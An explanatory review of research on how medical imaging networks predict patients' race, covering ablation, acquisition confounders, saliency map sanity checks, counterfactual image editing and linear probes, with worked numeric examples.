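Gichoya and colleagues say that one ninth of the image was, in most cases, almost as good as the whole for identifying race. That is a fair description of the results for the top row, which usually includes the shoulders and the base of the neck, but it overstates the results for the other six squares.

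Removing one part at a time works well when the signal is in one place. If several parts each carry enough information to predict race, removing any one of them changes little, so the search finds none of them. Failure to isolate a feature is therefore compatible with many ordinary features revealing race.

The signal is easier to locate in heart scans. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* reports that networks could tell Black from White patients very accurately from a single magnetic resonance image of the heart and its surroundings. Accuracy stayed high when the researchers removed the heart from the image, but was lower when they cropped the image tightly around the heart. Most of the information seemed to be in the surroundings, such as the fat under the skin, and in image artefacts. This may help explain why race was so hard to predict from heart ultrasound, which shows little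 besides the heart.

### Race from grey levels alone

The balance of light and dark is one feature that could be present all over an X-ray. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested whether this balance is enough to identify a patient's race. For each image, they counted the pixels at each of 255 grey levels and converted the counts to percentages. This removes all information about where the pixels were, so any rearrangement of the same pixels gives the same percentages.

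The study used 298,827 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and three American academic health centres. The best model, which combined many decision trees, separated Black patients from all others with an AUC of 0.77.

That figure pools all the collections, which probably inflates it. The AUC was 0.60 on MIMIC-CXR alone and 0.66 on the other three centres. Black patients account for about 18% of the MIMIC-CXR images but about 40% of the others. A model that could only detect whether an image came from MIMIC-CXR would place about 54% of Black patients' images, and 28% of everyone else's, in the group with more Black patients. Its AUC would be 0.5 + (0.54 − 0.28)/2, or 0.63, without any information about the patients.

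A signal remains within single centres. At the University of Minnesota, for example, the AUC for separating Black patients from all others was 0.73. Black patients' images had more pixels in a dark range that seems to correspond to background, skin, muscle and parts of the lungs, and fewer in a bright range that includes bone. Burns and colleagues caution that a grey level doesn't correspond to a single body part, because an X-ray lays all the tissues on top of one another, and that the pixel counts still reflect the patient's build. They also can't say whether the networks that saw whole images used grey levels in this way.

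### The view and the processing of the image

The balance of light and dark in an X-ray depends on both the patient and how staff take and process the image. In the standard view, the patient faces the detector and the beam passes from back to front. For patients too ill to stand, staff often take the image from front to back instead.

*Optimising Chest X-Rays for Image Analysis by Identifying and Removing Confounding Factors* (2022) explains that the front-to-back view exaggerates the size of the heart. Hospitals also mark such images with labels like "AP" or "supine". A network can therefore recognise the view easily. If staff take front-to-back images more often for one racial group than another, the view becomes a clue to race.

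Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (*Nature Communications*), traced part of the signal to how the x-rays were taken and processed. On MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, both the view and the image processing influenced networks' predictions of race. When Lotter corrected a diagnostic network for these technical differences, without using patients' race, the racial gap in underdiagnosis narrowed.

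An invented example shows how such a correction can help. Suppose a network misses 30% of ill patients in the standard view but only 10% in the front-to-back view. If 80% of the ill patients in one group have the standard view, the network misses 26% of them (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10%). If only 40% do in another group, it misses 18% (0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 10%). The gap disappears if the developers choose a separate cut-off for each view so that the network misses 20% in both. The network doesn't need to recognise race for any of this to happen. Lotter's result therefore offers a partial answer to the problem found by the audit that started the search, and a partial explanation of how networks predict race.

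### Beer, refried beans and knee X-rays

If the view and the processing explain part of the signal, could features of the clinic explain all of it? *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, a review of bias in medical AI, reports that networks trained to detect pneumonia and COVID-19 have relied on recognising which hospital an X-ray came from. In a 2024 paper in *Scientific Reports*, Hill, Koback and Schilling illustrated this danger by training networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

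Dartmouth Health's account of the study, *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, attributes the predictions about beans and beer to confounders, such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site, rather than to the knees themselves. If eating habits differ between the areas that the clinics serve, a network can predict diet by recognising the clinic. The networks could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. The researchers tried to remove the shortcuts, with little success. According to Hill, a network that cannot use one shortcut learns another it had ignored.

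This undermines any argument that infers a property of the body directly from a good score. It also gives a reason to distrust ablations, since the race signal and the bean signal seem similarly hard to remove. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, a critique of the language used about AI, cites the study alongside the warning that networks can find patterns even in random numbers. Differences between clinics are a greater worry here than chance patterns, because they would hold up on new patients from the same clinics, while chance patterns would fail on new patients.

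Gichoya's race result seems different from Hill's result. Hill's team trained and tested its networks on X-rays from the same study, so the same clinics could appear in both the training and test sets, but Gichoya's networks kept most of their accuracy at hospitals in other states.

The scores are also much higher. If a network relies entirely on a yes-or-no clue, such as whether an image came from a particular machine, its AUC can't exceed 0.5 + (*p* − *q*)/2, where *p* and *q* are the shares of the two groups that have the clue. An AUC of 0.98 would require the clue to be present in, say, 98% of one group and 2% of the other. Hospitals would have to image the two groups almost entirely on different machines, and there is no sign that they do.

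Finally, researchers have directly tested whether the equipment explains the predictions. Gichoya and colleagues report that race prediction remained robust when they trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital location. Burns and colleagues restricted their Emory data to one scanner model, then also fixed the voltage and exposure. A network given the full images still had an AUC of 0.99.

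Technical differences can still contribute, as Lotter found, and a test on other American hospitals can't rule out the influence of habits that all the hospitals share. But with the scanner and its main settings fixed, most of the remaining signal probably comes from the patients' build, soft tissue, bones and illnesses, and from how they were positioned. Diet, work, poverty and medical care all affect the body, and a network can combine many small average differences into an accurate guess even if no single difference reliably distinguishes the groups.

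## Can saliency maps or edited images show what a model relies on?

Ablation tests only the parts of an image that researchers think of removing. A saliency map could in principle reveal a feature nobody had suspected, because a program calculates the map from the network itself. Some researchers instead edit one feature of an image and measure how the model's output changes.

### How programs calculate saliency maps

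The simplest kind, gradient saliency, gives each pixel the rate at which the network's output score changes as that pixel gets brighter. If *x* is the image and *S* is the score, the map is:

*E*(*x*) = ∂*S*/∂*x*

Suppose an image has three pixels and the network computes *S* = 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃. The map is then (3, −2, 0.1). Brightening the first pixel by 0.1 raises the score by 0.3, the same change to the second lowers it by 0.2, and the same change to the third raises it by only 0.01. This network has the same map for every image, but a deep network's map varies from image to image and predicts only the effect of small changes.

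Grad-CAM, a popular method in medical imaging, works on features deep inside the network instead of pixels. Most image networks contain convolutional layers, which produce feature maps. A feature map is a grid of numbers recording how strongly some pattern, such as a curved edge, appears at each place. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps *A*ₖ of the last convolutional layer and gives each one a weight, which is the average gradient of the score over the map's *Z* cells:

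*α*ₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*S*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

It then adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative values with zero:

Grad-CAM(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σₖ *α*ₖ*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*))

Suppose two feature maps have four cells each. The gradients for map 1 are 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, so its weight is 0.5. The gradients for map 2 are all −1, so its weight is −1.

| Cell | Map 1 | Map 2 | Weighted sum | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
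| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the top left lights up. The top right, which counted against the answer, looks the same as the bottom right, where the network detected nothing. Grad-CAM is also coarse. DenseNet-121, a standard network for chest X-rays, reduces an image of 224 × 224 pixels to feature maps of 7 × 7 cells, which software then stretches to cover the image.

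### What the maps showed

Poplin and colleagues used a different kind of heat map for their retinal photographs. Their "soft attention" networks learned how much weight to give each region of a photograph, and the maps showed those weights. The researchers made 100 maps for each of eight predictions, shuffled them, and asked three ophthalmologists to mark whether each map highlighted blood vessels, the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) or nothing specific. The doctors did not know which prediction a map was meant to explain, so they could not just report what they expected to see.

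The maps highlighted recognisable anatomy, and the highlighted parts differed between predictions. This helped researchers choose which parts to investigate, but a highlighted blood vessel doesn't show whether the network responded to its width, colour or twists.

Saliency maps were less helpful for showing how models predict a patient's race from medical images. Gichoya's team made Grad-CAM maps for chest X-rays, CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of the hand and neck, but five radiologists who examined them found no region that stood out consistently.

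The researchers then took chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and blanked out the smallest rectangle containing every pixel that the maps had marked on each one. They used these images to test a network that they had trained on uncovered ones. Gichoya and colleagues report that the AUC stayed at 0.67 or above. The table in the preprint by Banerjee and colleagues gives higher figures, with the AUC falling from 0.93 to 0.88 for Asian patients and from 0.94 to 0.79 for Black and White patients. The preprint's text puts every score above 0.86, which contradicts the table.

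This test is crude because if a map marks two small spots in opposite corners, the rectangle covers almost the whole image. As in the blur test, the researchers didn't retrain the network on the altered images, which may account for some of the drop. Covering random rectangles of the same size would help show how much. The network still predicted race fairly well without the marked regions, so they did not contain all of the signal.

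### Why a spread-out signal defeats a heat map

A heat map can only show where the network is sensitive. If a network predicts race from the average brightness of an image with 50,000 pixels, every pixel has a gradient of 1/50,000, so the map is uniform. Software often rescales a map so that its highest value appears bright red, which can make tiny random differences look like hot spots, in different places for different patients. No map of locations could reveal that the network relies on average brightness. The same is true of the balance of grey levels, which carries some information about race, and of proportions, such as the width of the chest relative to its height.

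Gradients can also fail when information is duplicated. Suppose *S* is *x*₁ + *x*₂, capped at 1, so that either pixel alone can produce the full score. If both pixels are at 1, a small change to either leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are zero even though the score depends entirely on these two pixels. The patch tests suggest that information about race is duplicated in roughly this way.

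If the signal is spread out, we would therefore expect maps with no consistent pattern. But an unreliable method would also produce such maps.

### Do the maps reflect what the network learned?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests of whether a saliency method depends on what the network has learned. In one, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, from the output back to the input. In the other, they trained the network on shuffled labels, so it had to memorise its training images and could only guess on new ones. A map that explains what a network learned should change in both cases.

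Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Backprop discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM combines it with Grad-CAM. The maps from both looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no training.

Other methods gave results that could mislead someone judging by eye. Some multiply each pixel's gradient by its brightness. A black pixel then gets a value of zero whatever the network has learned, so the outline of an object on a dark background stays visible in the map. In such maps of one bird photograph, the bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original.

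Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, randomised the weights of networks they had trained to detect pneumonia and pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) in chest X-rays. They also compared maps from eight saliency methods with outlines or boxes drawn around the disease. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, which reach 1 if a map marks all of the diseased area and nothing else.

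| Method | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| The same average map for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI did significantly better than a fixed picture of where the disease usually is. But it failed the randomisation test on both diseases, because its maps changed too little when the model's weights were randomised.

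Grad-CAM and Guided Backprop passed that test on both diseases, while plain gradients failed on pneumothorax. Adebayo's team had found the reverse for Guided Backprop and plain gradients. The passing threshold may explain the conflict. To pass, a method's map from the random network had to resemble the original map less than the maps of two different patients resembled each other. This is hard for plain gradients because their maps look like noise and barely resemble one another.

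The maps also varied between separately trained networks of the same design. On a scale where 1 means identical, XRAI's pneumothorax maps had the highest average similarity, 0.64, compared with 0.98 for networks trained to outline the disease. The variation could mean that the maps are unreliable, or that the networks had learned to rely on different things.

Localisation tests assume that the network responds to the disease itself. Arun and colleagues note that a chest tube, which doctors use to treat a pneumothorax, also implies that the patient has one. If a network relied on the tube, an accurate map would mark the tube and score poorly on a localisation test. Randomisation is therefore the more relevant test for finding unexpected features, but a map can pass it without being accurate, because it shows only that the map depends on the network's weights.

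Later studies confirmed that the maps locate disease poorly. Saporta, Gui and colleagues, in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), compared seven methods with radiologists on ten findings, and all seven did worse. Grad-CAM fell furthest short of the radiologists on small findings and those with complex shapes. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist reviewed 150 maps of 3D scans from a standard network and judged that only 37 highlighted the right slice and none pointed accurately to the core of the lesion.

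Researchers still use Adebayo's tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both tests to networks that locate objects, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses weight randomisation to check maps from a new network design. In medicine, though, many people still judge maps by their appearance. Arun and colleagues cite a study in which eye specialists rated Guided Backprop highly. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a review of 14 studies, found that five had checked their explanations only by eye and none had tested how the explanations affected doctors' work.

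### Editing the image

Counterfactual editing changes a feature of an image, keeps the rest as similar as possible, and measures how the model's output changes. In one version, a program searches for the edit. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a study of retinal images, describes counterfactuals as artificial images with minimal, realistic and meaningful changes that make a classifier switch to a chosen answer. *A latent diffusion approach to visual attribution in medical imaging* describes a variant that alters the image until the classifier's output reaches a chosen probability.

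Such a search can turn up features that nobody had proposed. *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)*, a review, describes StylEx, a system that finds and displays features of eye photographs and chest X-rays that correlate with demographic information. According to the review, StylEx can't establish causes, and social and cultural factors may complicate the results.

Researchers who already suspect a model relies on a particular feature can choose the edit themselves. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) did this in *RoentMod* to test whether networks that diagnose several diseases use signs of one disease as a shortcut for another. Their tool, also called RoentMod, edits a real chest X-ray to follow a text instruction, such as "right upper lobe mass". It adds random noise to a compressed version of the image, then removes the noise step by step, guided by the text. The team built it from existing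 models, including a chest X-ray generator trained on MIMIC-CXR.

The researchers first checked the edits. RoentMod added each of eight diseases to 100 X-rays with no recorded findings, and two readers each examined 400 of the resulting images. (The paper describes both readers as board-certified radiologists in one place, but one as a radiology resident in another.) About 93% of the images looked realistic. For six of the diseases, the requested finding appeared in 89–99% of cases. They dropped the other two, emphysema and lung nodules, which appeared less reliably.

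For the main test, the researchers ran X-rays with no findings through four public models, along with six edited copies of each X-ray, each with a different disease added. They converted every output to a percentile of that model's outputs across the whole collection. If an X-ray's pneumonia output rises from the 30th percentile to the 80th after RoentMod adds a hernia, the edit has moved that output by 50 percentile points.

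All four models responded to diseases other than the one they were predicting. Ark+ was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its outputs for the other diseases by 20 to 58 points. ElixrB's outputs for pneumonia and pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) rose by 58 to 75 points.

The main weakness is that RoentMod often changed more than the researchers had asked for. The readers saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images with added oedema, and in 35–50% of those with each of the other added diseases. If a model gives these images a higher score for an enlarged heart, it may be right. A higher score for hernia after an edit that adds oedema is harder to explain this way, since most edits did not introduce medically unrelated diseases. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the edits may also include changes that people can't see, and the race findings are a good reason to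 take that possibility seriously.

Retraining gave further evidence of shortcuts. The team trained a new network on 65,315 real X-rays from the NIH collection and 136,000 synthetic ones, and it responded much less to irrelevant diseases. On other NIH X-rays, its AUC was 0.92 for hernia and 0.75 for pneumonia, compared with 0.82 and 0.68 for a public network trained only on real NIH images. Other differences in training might explain some of that gain. The new network also overcorrected, scoring a disease too low when another was present. The researchers attribute this to having added only one disease to each synthetic image.

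### What an edit can establish

As a cross-check, Cooke's team compared saliency maps from before and after the edits. They found that one of the public models focused on the added disease rather than the area where the disease it was predicting would normally appear. The maps were easier to interpret here because the researchers knew what they had changed.

An edit that changes only one feature can show that the feature affects the output, in which direction and by how much, whereas a heat map shows only where the output is sensitive. Editing also works for features that have no location, such as the balance of grey levels across a whole X-ray. In the two-pixel network, changing both pixels from 1 to 0 lowers the score from 1 to 0, which reveals the dependence that the gradient did not show. Changing only one pixel has no effect, so an edit needs to alter every copy of the information.

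Race is much harder to edit than a lung mass. Cooke and colleagues suggest using tools like RoentMod to check whether demographic changes affect a model's performance, but their own experiments only added diseases. An instruction to change a patient's race would alter whatever the generator had learned to associate with race, possibly including the view, the image processing and common illnesses. If the network's output changed, researchers wouldn't know which of these alterations had caused it. They would learn more by editing one suspected feature at a time, such as the grey levels or the apparent density of the bones.

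## Does a model trained only to diagnose also encode race?

Most of the race results so far come from networks trained on race labels. A hospital would use a network trained on diagnoses, so it matters more whether that kind of network also encodes race. Banerjee and colleagues tested this in their 2021 preprint by fitting a probe to a diagnostic network, and the probe predicted race fairly well. Later studies added baselines that make it seem much less likely that the network learned this from diagnosing disease.

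### How a linear probe works

The test has five steps:

1. Train a network to detect diseases in X-rays, without giving it race labels.
2. Freeze the backbone.
3. Remove the disease head and attach a new one, with random starting weights and one output for each racial group.
4. Run X-rays with race labels through the frozen backbone, and train only the new head to predict race from the features.
5. Measure the new head's AUC on patients it has not seen.

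The new head is a linear probe, so it can only compute a weighted sum of the features. If an X-ray has features *z*₁ to *z*ₙ, the probe estimates the probability that the patient belongs to a particular group as:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), where *s* = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ + *b*

Training adjusts only the weights *w* and the constant *b*. With three racial groups, each has its own weights and constant, and the software rescales the three outputs to add up to 1. DenseNet-121 produces 1,024 features, so the probe has 3 × 1,025 = 3,075 adjustable numbers, compared with about seven million in the backbone.

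In the earlier example of a network with two features, patient A had the features (3, 1), patient B had (1, 3), and the difference between the features tracked race. A probe with weights 1 and −1 and a constant of 0 gives patient A a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or 0.88, and patient B a probability of 0.12.

### The first test

Banerjee and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 on the 14 diagnostic labels in MIMIC-CXR, then fitted a probe for race. They also fitted one to a second network, which they had trained to recognise individual patients from their X-rays.

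| What the backbone learned | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| To detect disease | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| To recognise individual patients | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The scores for the second network are hard to interpret. Only 1,509 patients had the 20 frontal X-rays that the researchers required, and if the collection's overall proportions apply, about 45 of them were Asian. It is also unclear from the preprint whether the race probe was tested on new patients. If it was tested on patients from its training data, it could have memorised each patient's race, using features designed to identify individuals. This is less of a worry for the diagnostic network, because a probe with 3,075 adjustable numbers can't memorise the race of tens of thousands of patients.

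Banerjee and colleagues concluded that diagnostic networks are likely to learn "unintended cues related to race" and to use them in their decisions, even when race is poorly correlated with disease. Their test measured only how well a new head could predict race from the networks' features, so it does not show that the networks use those cues in their decisions.

The published paper gives neither set of scores in its main text or summary table. The 0.75 in that table for a network trained on an equal distribution of diseases is probably from a different experiment, not a revised version of the test, because Gichoya and colleagues list it among the tests of confounders. In a summary of their findings, they still write that race prediction held up in models optimised for clinical tasks.

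### Does the information come from learning to diagnose?

A probe's AUC of 0.86 is difficult to interpret without knowing what the same probe would score on a network that had never learned to diagnose anything. Glocker and colleagues supplied this comparison. They fitted race probes to four DenseNet-121 backbones, using X-rays from CheXpert:

| What the backbone learned from | White | Asian | Black |
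|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses of all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Diagnoses of White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The 95% confidence intervals extend about 0.01 either side of each score, so the gap between the random network and the other three is real, but the differences among those three are negligible.

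All four networks therefore encode race, but a probe predicts it no more accurately from the diagnostic network than from a network never trained on X-rays. Features that describe edges, textures and shapes in photographs also describe them in X-rays, and a probe can combine these features to predict race moderately well.

Even random weights preserve some information about the image. For example, a random layer will usually respond differently to a bright image than to a dark one, and the balance of grey levels alone carries some information about race.

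The network trained only on White patients could not have benefited during training from distinguishing between races. It could still have learned to measure things like chest shape, which varies among White patients and may also differ on average between groups. The near-identical scores therefore show that a network doesn't need to see several racial groups to develop features from which a probe can predict race.

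Glocker and colleagues also ran the test for sex, replacing the White-only network with one trained only on men. The probe's AUC was above 0.90 for the networks trained on all patients, on men only and on photographs. They found similar patterns on MIMIC-CXR and with a different network design.

The equal scores remove the main reason for thinking that diagnostic training teaches a network to recognise race. Developers often start from a network already trained on ImageNet, so a diagnostic network may retain general-purpose features that it had before training on X-rays. The diagnostic and photograph networks may still contain different information, because two sets of features can predict race equally well in different ways.

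The same caution applies to the probe of CheXzero that Yang's team compared with radiologists. The probe's AUC for identifying Black patients was 0.78, the same as for the photograph network here, though the two studies used different X-rays.

### Why a successful probe doesn't show that race is used

Even if diagnostic training had raised the score, this would not show that the network uses race to diagnose patients. A version of Glocker's example with coloured shapes shows that even a perfect score isn't enough. Suppose a network computes two features for each item and calls the item blue if their sum is positive:

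| Item | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cross | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Blue circle | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Orange cross | −1 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| Orange circle | −2 | −1 | −3 | −1 |

A probe that subtracts *x*₂ from *x*₁ identifies every shape correctly, so its AUC is 1. But shape has no effect on the network's answer, because the blue cross and the blue circle have the same sum.

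A probe that failed to detect race would be more informative than one that succeeded. Like the probe, the disease head computes a weighted sum of the features. If race shifts that sum, the head's weights already separate the groups to some extent, and a probe that can choose any weights should do at least as well. So if a linear probe with plenty of training data stayed at 0.5, the features would give the head little or no information about race. This is why Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to a medical test that never misses a case but has an unknown rate of false alarms.

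In practice, the probe hasn't cleared any of the diagnostic networks discussed here, because all of them scored above 0.5.

### Mammograms

In *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques*, Khara, Trivedi and colleagues (2024) applied the test to networks that grade breast density on a four-point scale, from almost entirely fatty to extremely dense. Dense tissue raises the risk of cancer and can hide tumours on a mammogram. The researchers used 451,642 images of 23,057 women from four Emory hospital sites. They trained three density networks on different groups of women, then fitted a probe to each network to distinguish Black from White women.

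| Network | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Trained to predict race | 0.95 |
| Density, Black women only | 0.81 |
| Density, White women only | 0.83 |
| Density, Black and White women | 0.79 |

The density network trained on both groups scored lowest, although it had about twice as much training data as either of the others. It should have scored highest if seeing both groups had taught a density network to distinguish them.

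Breast density differs somewhat between Black and White women. Radiologists graded 15% of Black women's examinations in the test set as almost entirely fatty, compared with 9% of White women's. But based on the full distribution of grades, predicting race from density alone would give an AUC of only about 0.57, so the probes must be detecting other features too.

Khara and colleagues did not report probing a network with random weights or one trained on photographs, so their results can't show whether learning to grade density added any information about race. The study shows that the pattern extends to a different kind of image and task, but it isn't an independent confirmation of the chest X-ray results, because Glocker is a co-author and the team followed the method of the 2023 paper. The dedicated race network scored 0.95, much higher than the 0.81 that Gichoya's team got on mammograms,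 which suggests that the earlier figure underestimated how much information about race mammograms contain.

### A lower score from a more careful baseline

*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, by Sutariya and Petersen, reports the lowest scores. They trained a DenseNet-121, pretrained on ImageNet, to diagnose disease on MIMIC-CXR. Their race probe had an AUC of 0.64 on new MIMIC-CXR patients and 0.62 on CheXpert. The result varied by less than 0.01 across five training runs.

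Sutariya and Petersen took several precautions with this baseline because earlier research had linked them to less bias. They used only frontal X-rays and one image per patient, choosing the image with the most disease labels. They also randomly rotated and flipped the images during training, which makes a network less likely to rely on incidental details of how an X-ray was taken.

They also balanced the MIMIC-CXR test set to have the same number of positive examples of each disease from each racial group, so that a probe could gain little from differences in how common the diseases are. This balancing can't explain much of the low score, though, because the CheXpert test set wasn't balanced this way and its AUC was slightly lower.

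Other differences from Glocker's experiment may matter more. Sutariya and Petersen trained on 34,400 images, while Glocker's main CheXpert network was trained on 76,205. They also added a fourth group, Hispanic patients, who can be of any race and so may be harder to separate from the rest. They didn't test these explanations individually, and they had no random or photograph network for comparison.

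The cropping and masking tests mentioned earlier each modified this baseline. Cropping the images to the lungs lowered the probe's AUC on CheXpert from 0.62 to 0.59, with almost no loss of diagnostic accuracy. Masking everything except the lungs and a margin around them lowered the probe's AUC to 0.57, but the AUC for diagnosis also fell, from 0.74 to 0.70. Both drops in the probe's AUC are small compared with the gap in AUC for race between these diagnostic networks and networks trained to predict race.

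### Why networks trained on race do so much better

Networks trained on race labels reach an AUC of about 0.98 on chest X-rays. Probes of the diagnostic networks scored between 0.62 and 0.86, excluding tests on cropped or masked images. The gap is larger than it looks, because near 1 a small difference in AUC reflects a large difference in how well the groups are separated. By the bell-curve formula used earlier for confounders, an AUC of 0.98 puts the two groups' average scores about 2.9 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.1 for an AUC of 0.78 and only 0.4 for 0.62.

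When a network trains on race labels, every layer can adjust to preserve and combine whatever distinguishes the groups. A probe on a diagnostic model can use only the features that the model learned for diagnosis. If the ratio of chest width to height were a useful clue, for example, a backbone trained on race could learn to compute it. If a diagnostic backbone produced only width and height as separate features, a linear probe could add or subtract them but not divide one by the other. If the backbone had discarded height, no probe could recover it.

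When Glocker's team trained a network on disease, sex and race labels together, its AUC for race was on average about 0.17 higher than that of a probe of the network trained only to diagnose. The gap for sex was only 0.07. The larger gap for race suggests that learning to diagnose does not by itself teach a network to recognise race as well as training on race labels does.

So there is little evidence that diagnostic networks acquire the full ability to identify race by accident. They contain a weaker and more general version of the information. An AUC of 0.78 is still well above chance, however, and the potential harm depends on how many diagnoses the signal affects, not just on how strong it is.

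### Controls for the probe itself

A probe is a small model that does some learning of its own, so its score depends on that learning as well as on the features. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to measure the probe's contribution, using probes that label words as nouns, verbs and other parts of speech.

*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes how to build a control task in two steps. First, give each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "walk" might always count as an adjective. Then relabel the whole text to match. The labels have no grammatical basis, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which label. The difference between the two scores is called selectivity:

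selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose one probe gets 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, while another gets 93% and 60%. The second result is much better evidence that the features encode grammar, despite the slightly lower score on the real labels, because the probe's selectivity is 33 points instead of 5. Barez and colleagues explain that when selectivity is low, a probe's success isn't enough to show that the features encode the information, though they may still encode it.

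This control relies on the same words appearing in both the training and test text. If we gave X-ray patients random race labels and tested the probe on new patients, memorising the training labels would not help, and any probe would score about 0.5. The control is useful when images of the same patient may be in both sets. If a probe still beats 0.5 with a random race label for each patient, it must be recognising individual patients. This would have been a good check on Banerjee's patient-recognition network.

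*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of language models, includes a variant that would transfer better to X-rays. This variant shuffles the real labels among cases that share a suspected clue, then trains a control probe on the shuffled labels. Researchers could shuffle race labels among patients of the same sex and age group whose X-rays show the same view. The control probe could then do better than chance only by detecting sex, age or view. If the real probe scored 0.78 and the control 0.60, the difference of 0.18 would have to come from something other than those three clues.

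*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in a control task, so a probe does best on the control by pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a misleading control result. One type of probe got 74% on random labels, only 20 points below its score on the real ones, which made it look like the least selective probe in the study. The researchers' other tests had pointed to the opposite conclusion. They suggest that the features themselves can help a probe learn random labels, in which case a high control score isn't due to the probe alone.

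For X-rays, comparing networks is usually more informative than randomising labels, but the choice of baseline matters. For Black patients in Glocker's experiment, the diagnostic network scored 0.11 higher than the random network but no higher than the photograph network. The comparison with the random network shows that race is easier to read from trained features than from random ones, but only the comparison with the photograph network tests whether training on diagnoses in particular helps.

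### How the probe's size and training data affect the result

A larger probe can find information that a linear one can't, but its success shows less about the network, because the probe may be computing more of the answer itself. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

Too little training data causes a different problem, because a linear probe on 1,024 features can usually fit even random labels perfectly for up to 1,025 patients. It may then do badly on new patients even though the features contain information about race. Researchers therefore have to measure the AUC on unseen patients, and a low score from a small sample is weak evidence that the information is absent. Adding labelled patients can raise the score without any change to the network, so scores from different studies are only roughly comparable. The scores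 in Glocker's comparison don't have this problem because all four networks had the same type of probe and the same training images.

Researchers can also check a detection method on data that contain no signal. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) did this in *SHORTKIT-ML* for a collection of methods for detecting sensitive information in a network's features. Three of the methods falsely detected such information in every artificial dataset that contained none. When the researchers applied 13 methods to features from seven networks processing CheXpert images, six or seven of the methods detected race in each network. Without the three unreliable methods, the count fell to three or four out of ten.

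## Do diagnostic models use the demographic information they encode?

There is fairly good evidence that some diagnostic networks use information about age. The evidence on race is mixed. In some studies, networks that encode race more strongly also have more unequal error rates, while in others, removing race from the features changes almost nothing. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers measured different things.

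### Do networks that encode more make more unequal errors?

The main evidence for use comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, a study that Gichoya and Ghassemi co-wrote. The team trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, one for every combination of:

- four diagnostic labels (no finding, enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, and pneumothorax)
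- four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex and race combined)
- six training methods, five of which were meant to make networks fairer or more robust
- 12 settings of the training procedure, such as how far each step moves the weights
- three random seeds

They fitted a linear probe to each network's frozen features to measure how strongly it encoded the attribute. They then compared how often the network missed illness in two groups, such as patients aged 18–40 and 80–100, or Black and White patients. A miss is a false positive for the "no finding" label, where the network marks an ill patient as healthy, and a false negative for the other labels, where it fails to detect the patient's disease. The gaps between age groups reached 30 percentage points.

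Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps:

| Diagnostic label | Attribute | Correlation (R) |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No finding | Sex and race combined | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Fluid around the lungs | Race | 0.71 |
| Pneumothorax | Sex | 0.59 |

These correlations are strong, but the reported significance levels imply that each is based on only about 24 to 34 networks. The networks in each correlation had the same label and attribute but different training settings, and the researchers excluded those with a diagnostic AUC below 0.7.

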